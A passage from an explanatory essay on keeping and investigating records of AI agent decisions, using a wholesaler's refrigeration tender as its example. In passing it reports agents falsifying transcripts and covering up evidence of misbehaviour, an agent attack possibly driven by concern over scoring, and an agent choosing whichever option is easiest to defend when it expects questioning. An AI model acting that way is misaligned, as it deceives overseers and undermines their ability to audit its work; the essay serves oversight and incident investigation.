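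Such records need protection, especially now that some agents have falsified transcripts. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record and monitor agents as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At least one copy of each log should be stored where the agent cannot change it.

### Access to the model

Logs are not enough when a question can only be settled by experiment. In July 2026, METR asked that independent investigators of serious incidents be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. According to The Decoder, it also wanted complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested retraining a model without parts of its data to see what difference those parts made.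 METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The Hugging Face investigators had no such access to the main model, so they couldn't test whether the agents' concern about scoring had caused the attack. Access to a working model is more useful for this kind of question than many more transcripts.

Developers may refuse to hand over a model or its training data because the model may be dangerous, as OpenAI's research model had proved to be, or because the data may be a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises, or a special connection with technical support, so that investigators can run tests without taking the weights away. The developer would still control the building and the software, so an inquiry should be able to choose its own tests and report any that the developer refuses.

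### Questioning before the run ends

People forget fastest at first, so it makes sense to question them early. Fiona Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher developed a booklet that witnesses can complete on their own soon after a crime. In an experiment published in 2009, people who filled it in after watching a filmed crime recalled more correct details a week later than people who hadn't. This experiment also tested memory for events, not reasons. An early account can also entrench a mistake, as it seems to have done for some of Hirst's participants. Still, the manager could have written down her main reasons on the afternoon of the award, before anyone knew about the breakdowns.

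An agent doesn't forget in this way, and if the full text and the model survive, a restored instance can answer questions later in the original's place. The main reason to question the original session before it closes is that the reasoning, the text or the model might be lost.

The wholesaler could do this automatically after every large purchase. It should question a copy of the session, because a question can influence what an agent does next, as Anthropic's reminders influenced Mythos 5. It should also question each subagent before its text disappears. It could first ask an open question, such as "Describe how you compared the bids", and then ask what would have changed the choice. Twenty answers would be better than one. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* advises investigators to treat their findings as rates rather than facts.

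The firm should label these answers as explanations given after the decision, because they may just elaborate on the approval note. If the agent's standing instructions mention that it will be questioned, it may choose whichever bid is easiest to defend.

### Privacy, secrecy and the cost of reading

Once a firm expects a lawsuit in England, it has to preserve relevant documents, and the Inquiries Act 2005 makes it an offence to deliberately destroy documents relevant to a public inquiry while it is under way. Neither rule helps if routine deletion has already removed them. A company may also reasonably fear that a complete log would be most useful to someone suing it. Ezell and colleagues say companies are unsure how incident records might affect their liability, which discourages them from keeping thorough ones.

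American accident investigators can listen to a cockpit voice recording, but to protect privacy, the law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release the audio, and the agency publishes only relevant parts of a transcript. The wholesaler could likewise let its lawyer read a competitor's prices and a referee's comments without showing them to the whole board. Aviation also shows the danger of keeping too little. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it.

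For large developers, reading the records costs much more than storing them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. At the earlier price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte, storing that much costs about

50,000,000 × $0.025 = $1.25 million a month

or less than three days of the review. A developer could therefore afford to keep more than it can read straight away, although every extra month increases the risk of a leak.

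### A file for the refrigeration tender

The wholesaler has only one transcript of a few megabytes, plus its attachments. In England, a firm usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so six years would be a reasonable time to keep the following.

| What to keep | What the lawyer could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's instructions, and a note from the employee who wrote them | What "overall value" was supposed to mean, and whether the firm had steered the choice |
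| The full text in the main agent's context when it chose, with a record of any compaction or edits | Which facts were still in view |
| The reasoning trace, or the encrypted copy and the account that can use it | Which considerations came up, and in what order |
| Every subagent's transcript, with the original bids and references | Whether "some concerns about reliability" was a fair summary |
| A separate log of tool calls that the agent can't edit | Whether the agent opened the documents it cites |
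| The exact model version and settings, and a way to run it | Whether a glowing reference would have changed the choice |
| Twenty answers from copies questioned on the day of the award | How the agent explained the choice before the breakdowns |

The model is the hardest item to keep, because the developer will probably retire it long before the six years are up. If the contract is large enough, the firm could run the main tests on the day of the award, changing the reference, the completion date and the refrigerant clause in turn. The firm would need a model that allows such edits. At the earlier price of $1 to read a 200,000-token context, running each of the three changes a hundred times would cost about $300, plus the cost of the model's output.

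If the manager makes the decision, the firm needs her notebook, her messages to Dan and the dates of her calls. It should also ask her to spend ten minutes that afternoon writing down what nearly made her choose another bid, what she didn't have time to check and who had spoken to her about the contractors. The lawyer can't run her decision again, so he will depend more on those notes than he would on any single item in the agent's file.
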